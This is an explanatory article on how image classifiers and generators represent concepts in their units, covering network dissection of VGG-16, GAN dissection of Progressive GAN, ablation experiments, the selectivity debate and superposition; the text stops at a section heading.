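# How Image Generators Represent Concepts in Their Layers, and What This Shows about Vision Networks

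## Layers, units and the evidence that a unit stands for a concept

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights through repeated small corrections on example data. Networks that work with images fall into two broad families. Classifiers take an image and return a label, such as "kitchen" or "ski resort", and generators produce an image from random numbers, a text prompt, or both. Engineers choose the training procedure for both kinds, but they do not write in concepts such as "tree". A network may therefore draw convincing trees even though the people who built it cannot point to any part of it that has to do with trees.

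Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside such networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different instances or contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" are concepts in this sense, and a regularity in a network's activity that people have no word for might be one too. It is hard to establish whether particular parts of an image network stand for concepts, and hard to decide what evidence would show that they do.

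### Layers, units and activation maps

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers and a colour image as three such grids. A network processes these grids in layers. Each layer takes the grids from the layer before and produces a new stack of grids, one per unit. Many authors call a unit a neuron or a channel. The number at each position in a unit's grid is the unit's activation there, and the whole grid is its activation map.

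In a convolutional network, a long-standing design for images, each unit has a small set of weights called a filter and applies the same filter at every position. Take a picture of four by four pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for light:

```
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0
```

Suppose the filter covers two by two pixels, with a weight of −1 on the two left-hand pixels and +1 on the two right-hand ones. At each position the unit multiplies pixels by weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative sum with zero. (This last step is a ReLU, or rectified linear unit; networks need some such non-linear step between layers.) Sliding the filter over the nine possible positions gives this activation map:

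```
0 2 0
0 2 0
0 1 0
```

The map is high where the picture passes from dark on the left to light on the right. Where it passes from light to dark, the sum is negative and the unit outputs zero. A unit in the next layer computes a similar weighted sum over the maps of all the units in the layer before it, so it can combine edges into corners or stripes. After a dozen layers, one activation can depend on a large part of the image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 values. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the map shows roughly where the unit is active.

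Many newer networks are transformers, which cut the image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch. A unit is then one place in that list, and its values across the patches make up the activation map. Where a network applies a step such as ReLU to each unit separately, there is some reason to treat single units as natural objects of study. But a transformer also passes a running total, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and no operation there singles out particular axes. One could rotate all the axes, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have the same network with different units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for units that have a step like ReLU applied to them separately, and asks whether a single neuron is interpretable only in that case.

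### From pixels to a label, and from noise to pixels

A classifier's first layers receive only pixels, so they can respond to little beyond edges and colours. Anything like an object has to be represented later, just before the label, so we would expect to find units that match whole objects near the end.

A generator runs the other way. Its first layers may work on a grid of only four by four positions, which is too coarse to place a door. Its last layers output colours, and by then the network must have largely settled which objects go where. So one might look for object units somewhere in the middle. This inference is based only on what the task requires, and it has to be checked by measurement in any given network.

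The direction also changes what an activation means. A classifier's unit responds to a tree that is already in the photograph. Bau and colleagues stress that a generator's unit activates before the image exists, so it is part of the computation that draws the tree and cannot be detecting it.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two networks during training, a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a list of random numbers (512 of them in one GAN that Bau and colleagues studied) and turns it, layer by layer, into an image. The discriminator takes a mixture of generated images and real photographs and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training alternates between changing the discriminator's weights to make its estimates more accurate and changing the generator's weights so that its images get higher estimates. The generator never receives a photograph, and in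 the basic design it receives no labels either, so anything it learns about trees comes through the discriminator. After training, engineers usually set the discriminator aside. A single pass through the generator then produces an image, and the same random numbers always produce the same image.

A diffusion model needs many passes. For training, engineers take an image x and mix it with random noise ε in proportions that depend on a step number t:

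x_t = a_t · x + b_t · ε

They then train a network to estimate ε from x_t and t, minimising the squared error. To produce a new image, one starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate that noise, removes part of the estimate and repeats, often for tens of steps, with the same weights each time. In text-to-image models, a separate network converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which enter the denoising network at many of its layers and affect the estimate at every step. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The denoising network may be a U-Net, which shrinks its internal grid, processes it and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between matching sizes. It may also be a diffusion transformer, a stack of identical transformer blocks that act on patches. Both designs have to recognise as well as draw, because at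 each step the network receives a half-formed picture and must detect what is already there in order to sharpen it. A concept can therefore be located by step as well as by layer.

### Three grades of evidence for a tree unit

Suppose a researcher labels a unit a "tree" unit. The weakest evidence for this label is that the unit is active where trees appear. Researchers can measure how much the active region of the unit's map overlaps the region that trees cover. A probe, a small model trained to predict "tree" or "no tree" from the activations, provides equally weak evidence.

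Such evidence does not settle what the unit represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If correlation were enough, such a cell would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. The tree unit might likewise be a unit for foliage or for rough green texture. Two checks that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) applies to language models are useful here. Sensitivity means that the unit responds to trees in their various forms, including bare ones in winter, and specificity means that it does not respond strongly to anything else, such as green awnings. Even a unit that passes both checks may play no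 part in producing the image, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an internal state can carry relevant information in an easily readable form without affecting anything the system does.

The second grade of evidence is that removing the unit removes trees. Researchers force the unit's activation to zero, which they call ablation, let the rest of the network run, and look at the output. In the reverse test, insertion, they force the activation to a high value and check whether a tree appears. Write h for the unit's activation and y for the number of tree pixels in a generated image. For the first grade of evidence, researchers compare p(y | h) with p(y) to see whether knowing h helps predict y. For the second, they compare p(y | do(h := 0)) with p(y), where "do" means that they set the value themselves. A unit can meet the first standard without meeting the second. If some earlier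 unit separately drives both the supposed tree unit and the trees, then h predicts y, but setting h to zero doesn't change y.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of evidence supports, using language models as its example. An intervention shows that changing a part changes the output under the conditions tested. It does not show that the part is *the* mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new conditions. If setting a unit to zero removes the trees from an image, other units may be able to draw trees without it. The trees may also have disappeared because the intervention spoiled fine texture everywhere. To check for this, a careful experimenter counts what else changed and removes an equal number of unrelated units for comparison. Zero might also be a value the unit rarely takes in normal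 use, in which case the intervention puts the network in a state that training did not prepare it for.

An average drop in tree pixels over many images does not show what the unit did in one particular image. With a generator, an experimenter can test this by feeding in the same random numbers twice, once with the unit on and once with it off, and comparing the two pictures. The comparison shows the effect of that intervention on that image, but not what would happen with another image or a smaller change to the unit. The test is less direct with a classifier, because its output contains no trees to remove. The experimenter sees only that some labels change, for example that the network confuses forests with fields more often.

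The third grade, which is much harder to pin down, is that the network uses the unit as a person uses the concept of a tree. A person with the concept expects a trunk under the crown and a shadow on the ground, recognises a tree in a child's drawing, can picture one growing through a roof, and can be wrong about trees. Beckmann and Queloz list the requirements that philosophers have proposed. Besides sensitivity, specificity and a causal role, the system should use the internal state in a way that explains its success at the task, and there should be a difference between applying the concept correctly and incorrectly. One proposal bases this difference on function. If training kept a unit because its response to trees reduced errors, then the unit's function is to respond to trees, and a response to a green umbrella is a mistake. Without some such standard, one could equally say that the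 unit correctly represents "trees or green umbrellas".

Philosophers disagree about whether something must be capable of error to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from the philosopher Harding: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the system can misrepresent the property. The paper keeps similar versions of the first two but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so need not be part of a test for representations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three as jointly sufficient for a representation. The third criterion is awkward to apply to an image generator because the generator is not given a scene that it could misrepresent. One would have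 to measure error against the prompt or against what training images contain.

Even if a unit did everything on the list, the largest question would remain, which is whether such behaviour amounts to understanding or only resembles it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it can support attributing understanding to language models, though of a different kind from human understanding. Extending that claim to image networks needs a separate argument. A unit that fails may also do so for an uninteresting reason. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, it could stand for a coherent concept that only partly overlaps with "tree".

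A study only needs to reach the grade that its purpose requires. Baker and colleagues, whose own levels are similar, say that the later ones are not more correct and that each serves different research. For example, someone who only wants a tool for erasing trees from pictures needs the second grade but not the third.

### Reuse across images, within a network and between networks

Researchers often say that a network "reuses" a part, which can mean one of three things. The first is reuse across images, where one unit is active on an oak in one picture and on a pine in another. Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept already requires this. A unit that was active on only one training photograph would be closer to a memory of that photograph than to a concept.

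Reuse can also happen across layers or denoising steps while the network produces one image. Shortcuts and the residual stream carry activations forward, so several later layers can use the same signal. A diffusion model has the same weights, and therefore the same units, at every step, but a unit may do different work at different steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) conjectures that some components may specialise in early steps and others in late ones, though the model it studies generates text rather than images.

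"Reuse" has a looser meaning for separately trained networks, since they share no parts. The claim is that both arrived at a similar unit. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this claim, that the same computational patterns recur but possibly in different internal form, from a strong form, that the internal representations themselves converge. Comparing activation maps on the same images tests the strong form only by correlation. Baker and colleagues describe a more demanding test called stitching, which feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of another and checks how well the combination still performs.

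### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit that responds to trees may also respond to something that seems unrelated, such as car doors. Such a unit is called polysemantic. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed with small artificial networks. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern of values over several units. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere, and when one concept is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if few concepts are active at a time.

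Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours in two units. The values below are those of unit one and unit two:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Reading a colour back means multiplying the two stored values by that colour's pair, adding the products and replacing a negative sum with zero. For pure red this gives 1 for red and −1/2, which becomes zero, for green and blue. Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the right colours are recovered, but at half strength. The scheme fails when all three are present. Equal amounts of red, green and blue add up to (0, 0), the same as black, and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) cannot be told apart from a dark red with (1/3, 0, 0).

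Whether the hypothesis describes real networks is still disputed, and polysemantic units may have other causes. But this small example shows how removing a unit to test what it represents can mislead. Setting unit one to zero eliminates red and leaves green and blue at three quarters of their strength. An experimenter might therefore call it the red unit, although it helps store all three colours. Setting unit two to zero leaves red unchanged but makes green and blue indistinguishable.

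## A scene classifier whose units detect objects

VGG-16 is a convolutional classifier with thirteen convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. One copy learned to name places from Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs, each with one of 365 labels such as "runway" or "ski resort". It names the place correctly in 53.3% of new photographs, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. The labels apply to whole pictures rather than to the objects in them, and none of them is "airplane". Yet in 2020 Bau and colleagues found a unit in the last convolutional layer that is active on airplanes, and others that are active on snow, mountains, houses and trees.

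A network could learn to name places without any unit that detects airplanes. Five of the 365 classes relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs in these classes do not always contain an airplane, and a runway might also be recognisable from flat tarmac under a wide sky. Even if the network did learn to use airplanes as evidence, it could spread the information over hundreds of units, so that no single one matched airplanes. The finding is therefore both that the network detects objects nobody labelled for it and that single units do so.

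### How dissection scores a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a way to measure this for every unit in a layer. It requires a large set of images in which the region of each concept is known. For one unit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass all the images through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Choose a threshold that the unit exceeds at only a small share of positions over the whole set. This share was 0.5% in 2017 and 1% in 2020. Each unit gets its own threshold, so a unit with generally large values has no advantage.
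3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the concept regions, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation, and mark every position above the threshold. These positions are the unit's active region.
4. For each concept, add up over all images the area that the active region shares with the concept, and divide it by the area that the two cover together. This is the IoU, or intersection over union.
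5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the IoU exceeds 4%.

The 2017 version takes its concept regions from Broden, a collection that merges several labelled image sets and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The 2020 version instead uses a second network, trained to outline things in pictures, to mark 1,825 concepts in photographs that VGG-16 had not trained on. The second network's outlines of objects reach a mean IoU of only 23.4% with human ones, so part of any mismatch between a unit and a concept may come from errors in the outlines.

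Suppose the images have a million positions and airplanes cover 20,000 of them. With the threshold from 2020, a unit's active region covers 10,000 positions. If 2,500 of those lie on airplanes, the union is 20,000 + 10,000 − 2,500 = 27,500 positions, and the IoU is 2,500 / 27,500, or about 9%.

That is close to the score of VGG-16's real airplane unit, number 150, which reaches 9.0%. A unit unrelated to airplanes would have only about 1% of the airplane area in its active region, or 200 positions, which gives an IoU of 0.7%. Under this activation threshold, no unrelated concept, however large, can be expected to score above 1%. The 4% cut-off is therefore well above chance, but it is still lenient. In the example, a unit would pass with an overlap of about 1,150 positions, even though nearly nine tenths of its active region would lie outside airplanes.

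A test on ImageNet gives better evidence than IoU that unit 150 detects airplanes. ImageNet is a separate collection of photographs with object labels, two of which are kinds of airplane. Bau and colleagues classified a picture as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded a fixed value. This rule was right 85.6% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would give 50%. A unit can distinguish pictures with airplanes from pictures without them fairly well even if it outlines the airplanes badly.

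### What the units matched

In conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of matching units is higher than the number of concepts, since more than one unit matched "airplane" and more than one matched "head". Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. As one would expect in a classifier, objects become more common towards the output, and parts peak slightly before them. The 2017 study found a similar order in AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, where colours and textures dominate the first two layers and more objects and parts appear in the fifth.

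The training task also affects which concepts appear. Across several designs, networks trained on places had more distinct detectors than the same networks trained on ImageNet, even though ImageNet's labels are names of objects. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of many objects, so detecting them helps a network recognise the scene. A network trained to colour grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Both results fit their hypothesis that units come to represent whatever concepts the task requires.

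A follow-up study gives some reason to be cautious about the units' names. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) further trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on places. One unit that had matched white dogs ended up matching waterfalls. Of the 117 units whose label changed, 47 went to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. Much of the activity of a unit called "dog" may therefore come from white, ragged texture.

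### Mixing the units at random

If any direction in a layer's activations matched some concept, there would be nothing special about units. Earlier work on classifiers had reported no difference between single units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places. At each position, they multiplied the list of 256 activations by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new value was a weighted mixture of all the old ones.

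Rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo the mixing by first multiplying by the transpose of Q, and the network then gives exactly the same labels as before. But when the researchers dissected the mixtures as though they were units, they found 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations also lowered the number, with larger ones lowering it more. If concepts lay equally in all directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

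Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and found a drop in both networks. They also retrained the upper layers of the places network twice, reaching 51.9% accuracy with ordinary activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. So the upper layers can learn the task about equally well from activations that people cannot read unit by unit.

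The test shows that not every direction is as good as a unit, but it compares units only with random directions, so it does not show that units are the best. If the network stored a concept in a particular combination of units, as it would under the superposition hypothesis, a random combination would be very unlikely to match it.

### Removing units from the classifier

The evidence so far is that units correlate with concepts. To find out what the units do, Bau and colleagues set them to zero in VGG-16, without retraining it, and measured the effect on each scene class separately. For "ski resort", they measured how accurately the network separated ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups balanced so that guessing gives 50%. They ranked the 512 units of conv5_3 by how much removing each one alone reduced this accuracy on training photographs, then removed groups of units and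 tested on new photographs. The four top-ranked units match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network keeps most of its ability to recognise ski resorts with only 20 of the 512 units, and loses nearly all of it when those 20 are removed. Results for other scenes were similar. When the researchers removed the 20 most important units for each class, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

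The fall in the last column, from 53.3% to 52.6%, is small, but one class cannot account for all of it. With 365 classes of equal size, misclassifying every ski resort image would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Accuracy must therefore have fallen on some other classes too, as one would expect if the snow and tree units help detect several kinds of scene. This agrees with another of the paper's results, that the units with the clearest concepts tend to be important to many classes.

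The test shows that the classifier depends on these units to recognise ski resorts. It does not settle whether one of them represents snow or just bright white surfaces. The experimenters chose the 20 units for their effect on accuracy, and the labels come from the separate overlap score.

The same study also examined these units under adversarial attacks, which are changes to a photograph that people can't see but that are designed to make the classifier wrong. In one example, the attack changed the classifier's label from "ski resort" to "bedroom". Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas, at places where the picture contains no such things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class and to the false one. This supports the view that the label depends on these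 units. It also shows that a bed unit can be strongly active where there is no bed, which looks like misrepresentation.

### Do selective units matter for accuracy?

Two years before the VGG-16 study, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had cast doubt on the whole approach. They measured how far each unit favours one class. Let μ_max be the unit's average activation on the class where this is highest, and μ_rest its average over all the other classes:

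selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The value is 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class. They removed units one at a time from three classifiers, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, and measured how much the error grew. Selectivity hardly predicted this increase. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where removing less selective units increased the error more, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that methods which study highly selective units may be misleading.

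Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage from removing a unit. When they removed a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

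Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit would turn up some large drops by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer, using a rotation like the one described above, and the worst drops were smaller. For each class they then removed the units that hurt it most, one after another. Removing ten such units lowered accuracy on the class by more than 40% on average, while removing units at random had a negligible effect. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it is a good predictor of the unit's largest effect on any single class.

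Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to ablation itself. It shows what happens when a network loses a unit that it had during training, which leaves open whether the network needed to develop such a unit at all. It can also miss an important property that several units share. So they changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

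loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity of the units)

Training discourages selective units when α is negative and encourages them when it is positive. For ResNet18, a convolutional classifier trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Another network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Every network performed worse when training encouraged selectivity. Selectivity could have shifted from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination and found that its selectivity had also fallen.

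These results are compatible because they support different claims. Morcos and colleagues are right that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues found the same. For particular scenes, the evidence favours Zhou and colleagues, because the classifiers they tested do rely on particular units, and the 2020 results for VGG-16 extend this to all 365 classes. Leavitt and Morcos show that networks in general can be trained to good accuracy with much less selective units. This is not evidence against a causal role for the snow unit in a network that has one. The retraining test on rotated activations also shows that good accuracy does not require readable units.

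None of the sceptical experiments measured selectivity for concepts, and Morcos and colleagues say so themselves. Selectivity for concepts can differ greatly from selectivity for classes. If trees appear equally often in half of a network's scene classes, a flawless tree unit has a class selectivity of about (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or one third, because trees belong to no class in particular. *Selectivity considered harmful* regulates this index, so it leaves open whether its low-selectivity networks still contain units for wheels or snow. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further than this evidence allows when it suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring for understanding networks. Class selectivity may also matter at some stages of training and not others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports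 that it is important for learning during the first passes through the training data.

### What the overlap score misses

Dissection can only find concepts that somebody has put in the labelled set. A unit that matches something else will either score badly or receive the nearest available name. In AlexNet, for example, dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". (Human raters accepted 71% of dissection's labels in that network's last convolutional layer, against 91% of labels that people had written.)

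The fixed threshold also makes the result depend on a concept's size. If a unit is active at 1% of all positions, its IoU with a concept that covers more than 25% of them is below 4%, even if the unit is active only inside that concept. A unit that responded only to something that fills much of most pictures would therefore count as uninterpretable.

The threshold also discards most of the unit's activity. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that dissection uses only the very highest activations. They found that a unit's label depends partly on the choice of threshold, and that lower ranges of activation matched different categories of label. They also found signs that the network uses several of these ranges in its decisions.

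The score also fails to identify units whose activity rises when a concept is missing. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as encoded absence, meaning that adding the concept to an otherwise unchanged image lowers the unit's activation. For example, a unit with a positive weight from a fur unit and a negative weight from a unit for a certain kind of snout will be most active on fur without that snout, but dissection would call it a fur unit.

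To test for it in ImageNet classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activate each unit in the last layer before classification, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, the mean activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the patch that activates the unit least. The effect was similar in a ResNet-50 and weaker in a transformer. Pasting a patch only approximates adding a concept to a scene, but the small effect of random patches shows that the disturbance alone does not explain the drop. In examples from the ResNet-50, features of one dog breed often suppressed a unit that supports a similar breed. This observation comes from looking at selected patches, without a systematic count.

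An earlier extension of dissection allowed labels containing "not", such as "water and not blue". Hesse and colleagues inserted the concepts that this method had marked with "not", and activation fell no further than with random patches. This is probably because the method only checks that the concept doesn't overlap with the unit's active region. That is true of most concepts for most units, but few of those concepts suppress the unit.

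Encoded absence also complicates the ablation tests. The unit in the example falls towards zero when the snout appears, so an experimenter who forces it to zero affects the later layers much as the snout would. Accuracy on the dog's breed may then drop because the zero is false evidence for a rival breed, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had lost its detector for fur.

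## A GAN that draws churches, kitchens and bedrooms

Progressive GAN is a generator that turns 512 random numbers into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined several copies of it, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms, from a large collection called LSUN. The 2020 study of VGG-16 also examined this generator. Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs since then, so Progressive GAN's importance is now historical. As far as Bau and colleagues knew, their study was the first systematic analysis of what a GAN represents internally.

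Each layer of the generator must contain information about trees. The later layers receive only the activations of the layer before them, so everything in the picture depends on those activations. It is uncertain whether a few units hold the information about trees or it is spread across all of them.

### Dissection without an input photograph

In a classifier, dissection compares a unit's activation map with the objects in the input photograph. A generator has no input photograph, so Bau and colleagues used the picture it produces. They fed the generator random numbers, recorded the unit's map while it made the picture, and passed the picture to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as "tree", "door", "sky" and so on. They computed the IoU between the unit's map and the pixels with each label, as in the classifier.

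The threshold differs between the two studies. In 2020 a unit's active region was always the top 1% of its activations. In 2018 Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold t for each pair of unit and concept, so that knowing whether the activation exceeds t reveals as much as possible about where the concept is:

t = the value that maximises I / H

Here I is the mutual information between the active region and the concept's region, and H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two. The threshold t was chosen on a separate set of pictures, so that it could not fit the test pictures by luck. Because the active region is not fixed at 1%, it can overlap substantially with a large object, but IoU scores from the two studies are not comparable.

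With this method, one unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units out of 512 that matched tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas, one of them with an IoU of 0.29.

The generator's grid grows from 4 by 4 positions in the first layers to 8 by 8 in layer 4, 16 by 16 in layer 5 and 256 by 256 near the end. The concepts that units match also change with depth. In the living-room generator, the first layer has almost no units that match objects, apart from two that tend to match ceilings. Many units in layers 4 to 7 match objects and parts of objects, and from layer 10 onwards units match materials, edges and colours. In VGG-16, by contrast, object units are most common in the last convolutional layer, close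 to the output label.

When Bau and colleagues dissected a kitchen generator in 2020, the variety of objects and parts peaked at layer 5. In that layer, 19 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, one matched a material and six matched colours. VGG-16's last convolutional layer, by contrast, matched more objects than parts. The difference did not come from the list of concepts, which was the same for both networks. Perhaps drawing an oven requires separate control over its top and bottom, while recognising a kitchen requires only detecting an oven somewhere in the image, but nobody tested this.

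To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator in a word or two. At least half of the descriptions agreed for 201 units, but not for the other 311. Dissection gave confident labels to 154 of the 201, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. It gave no confident label to the other 47, in some cases because the segmentation network has no category for what the unit represents. For example, one unit is active on the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture.

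### The average causal effect

High overlap does not show that tree units draw the trees. To test that, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off and on. Let U be a set of units in one layer and let f stand for all the later layers:

```
units off:  x_off = f(0 for the units in U, other activations unchanged)
units on:   x_on  = f(k for the units in U, other activations unchanged)
```

Each unit in U has its own value in k, namely its average activation at places where the concept appears. The segmentation network then labels both pictures. Let s(x) be 1 at positions that it labels "tree" and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over many pictures and positions, s(x) is the expected share of the area that trees cover. The average causal effect is the difference between the two cases:

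ACE(U → tree) = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Bau and colleagues divide this by the area that the concept normally covers, so that they can compare rare concepts with common ones.

The measure can disagree with overlap. Suppose a picture has ten positions and trees cover positions 1 to 4. In one layer, unit A is active at exactly those four positions, unit B at 1 to 3 and unit C at 2 to 4. The later layers draw a tree wherever B or C is active, and use A for something else, such as the colour of the ground under the trees.

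| Units forced off or on | IoU with trees | Tree area, units on | Tree area, units off | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 100% | 30% | 0.7 |
| C | 0.75 | 100% | 30% | 0.7 |
| B and C together | – | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

Unit A has perfect overlap and no effect on trees. Overlap depends only on where a unit is active, and the effect depends on what the later layers do with its activation. The example also shows why it is not enough to test units one at a time. Removing B alone removes only a quarter of the tree area, because C still produces trees at positions 2 to 4. (Dividing by the usual tree area of 40% would turn the last value, 1.0, into 2.5.)

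Bau and colleagues found that objects in real generators also tend to depend on several units, so they searched for sets. They could not try every set, since there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Instead they gave each unit u a number α_u between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to intervene on it:

```
partly off:  (1 − α_u) · r_u
partly on:   α_u · k_u + (1 − α_u) · r_u
```

Here r_u is the unit's ordinary activation. They then adjusted all the α values in small steps to minimise

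−ACE(α) + λ · ‖α‖

The second term is a penalty that grows with the size of the α values, so the search tends to pick small sets of units. Each unit's α starts in proportion to its IoU. In the made-up layer, A would start with the highest α, but that α would fall because it adds to the penalty without adding to the effect. After the search, the researchers kept the 20 units with the largest α.

For a rare object such as a door, most positions would give the search no useful information. Half of the positions it used therefore already contained the object, and the other half were places where the object would appear if *all* units were set to their k values. The search left out places where even this would not produce a door, but the final measurements include them.

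The 2020 study dropped the search and took the 20 units with the highest IoU, which still had large effects. Overlap is thus a usable shortcut for finding causal units, though high overlap doesn't guarantee that a unit is causal. In his thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) calls the idea that one neuron represents one concept simplistic, but adopts it as a starting point, knowing that networks may spread concepts over many neurons.

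### Which objects disappear

In 2020 Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees from layer 4 of a church generator and measured 10,000 random pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The pictures remained about as realistic and the buildings did not change, which is evidence that removing the units does not simply spoil detail everywhere. The tree units therefore meet the second grade of evidence as a group. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

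Walls and windows appeared where a tree had hidden part of a church. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had already computed these hidden parts, and take this as a strong sign that it models the structure of the scene beyond the visible pixels. A simpler possibility is that, once the tree signal is gone, the later layers extend the wall from the activations around the gap, just as they draw walls anywhere else. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to look for signs of the hidden window in layer 4 before removing the tree.

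Some objects are much harder to remove than others. In a conference-room generator, removing 20 units eliminated most of the area covered by people, curtains or windows, with a different set of units for each. Removing 20 units for tables or chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. The difficulty also depends on the scene, as windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, the windows shrank or a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced them.

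In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues propose that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. A conference room needs chairs, for example, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. The hypothesis is plausible, but there is another possible explanation. The experiment removed 20 units for every object, and objects that nearly always appear may have more units. The living-room generator has 65 units in one layer that match sofas, so removing 20 would leave 45. To test the hypothesis, one would need to remove the same share of each object's units and see whether required objects are still harder to remove.

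Single units show the same redundancy. Unit 314 of the kitchen generator matches windows, and a threshold on its peak activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window. But the generator also draws large windows when this unit is inactive.

### The same door units in different places

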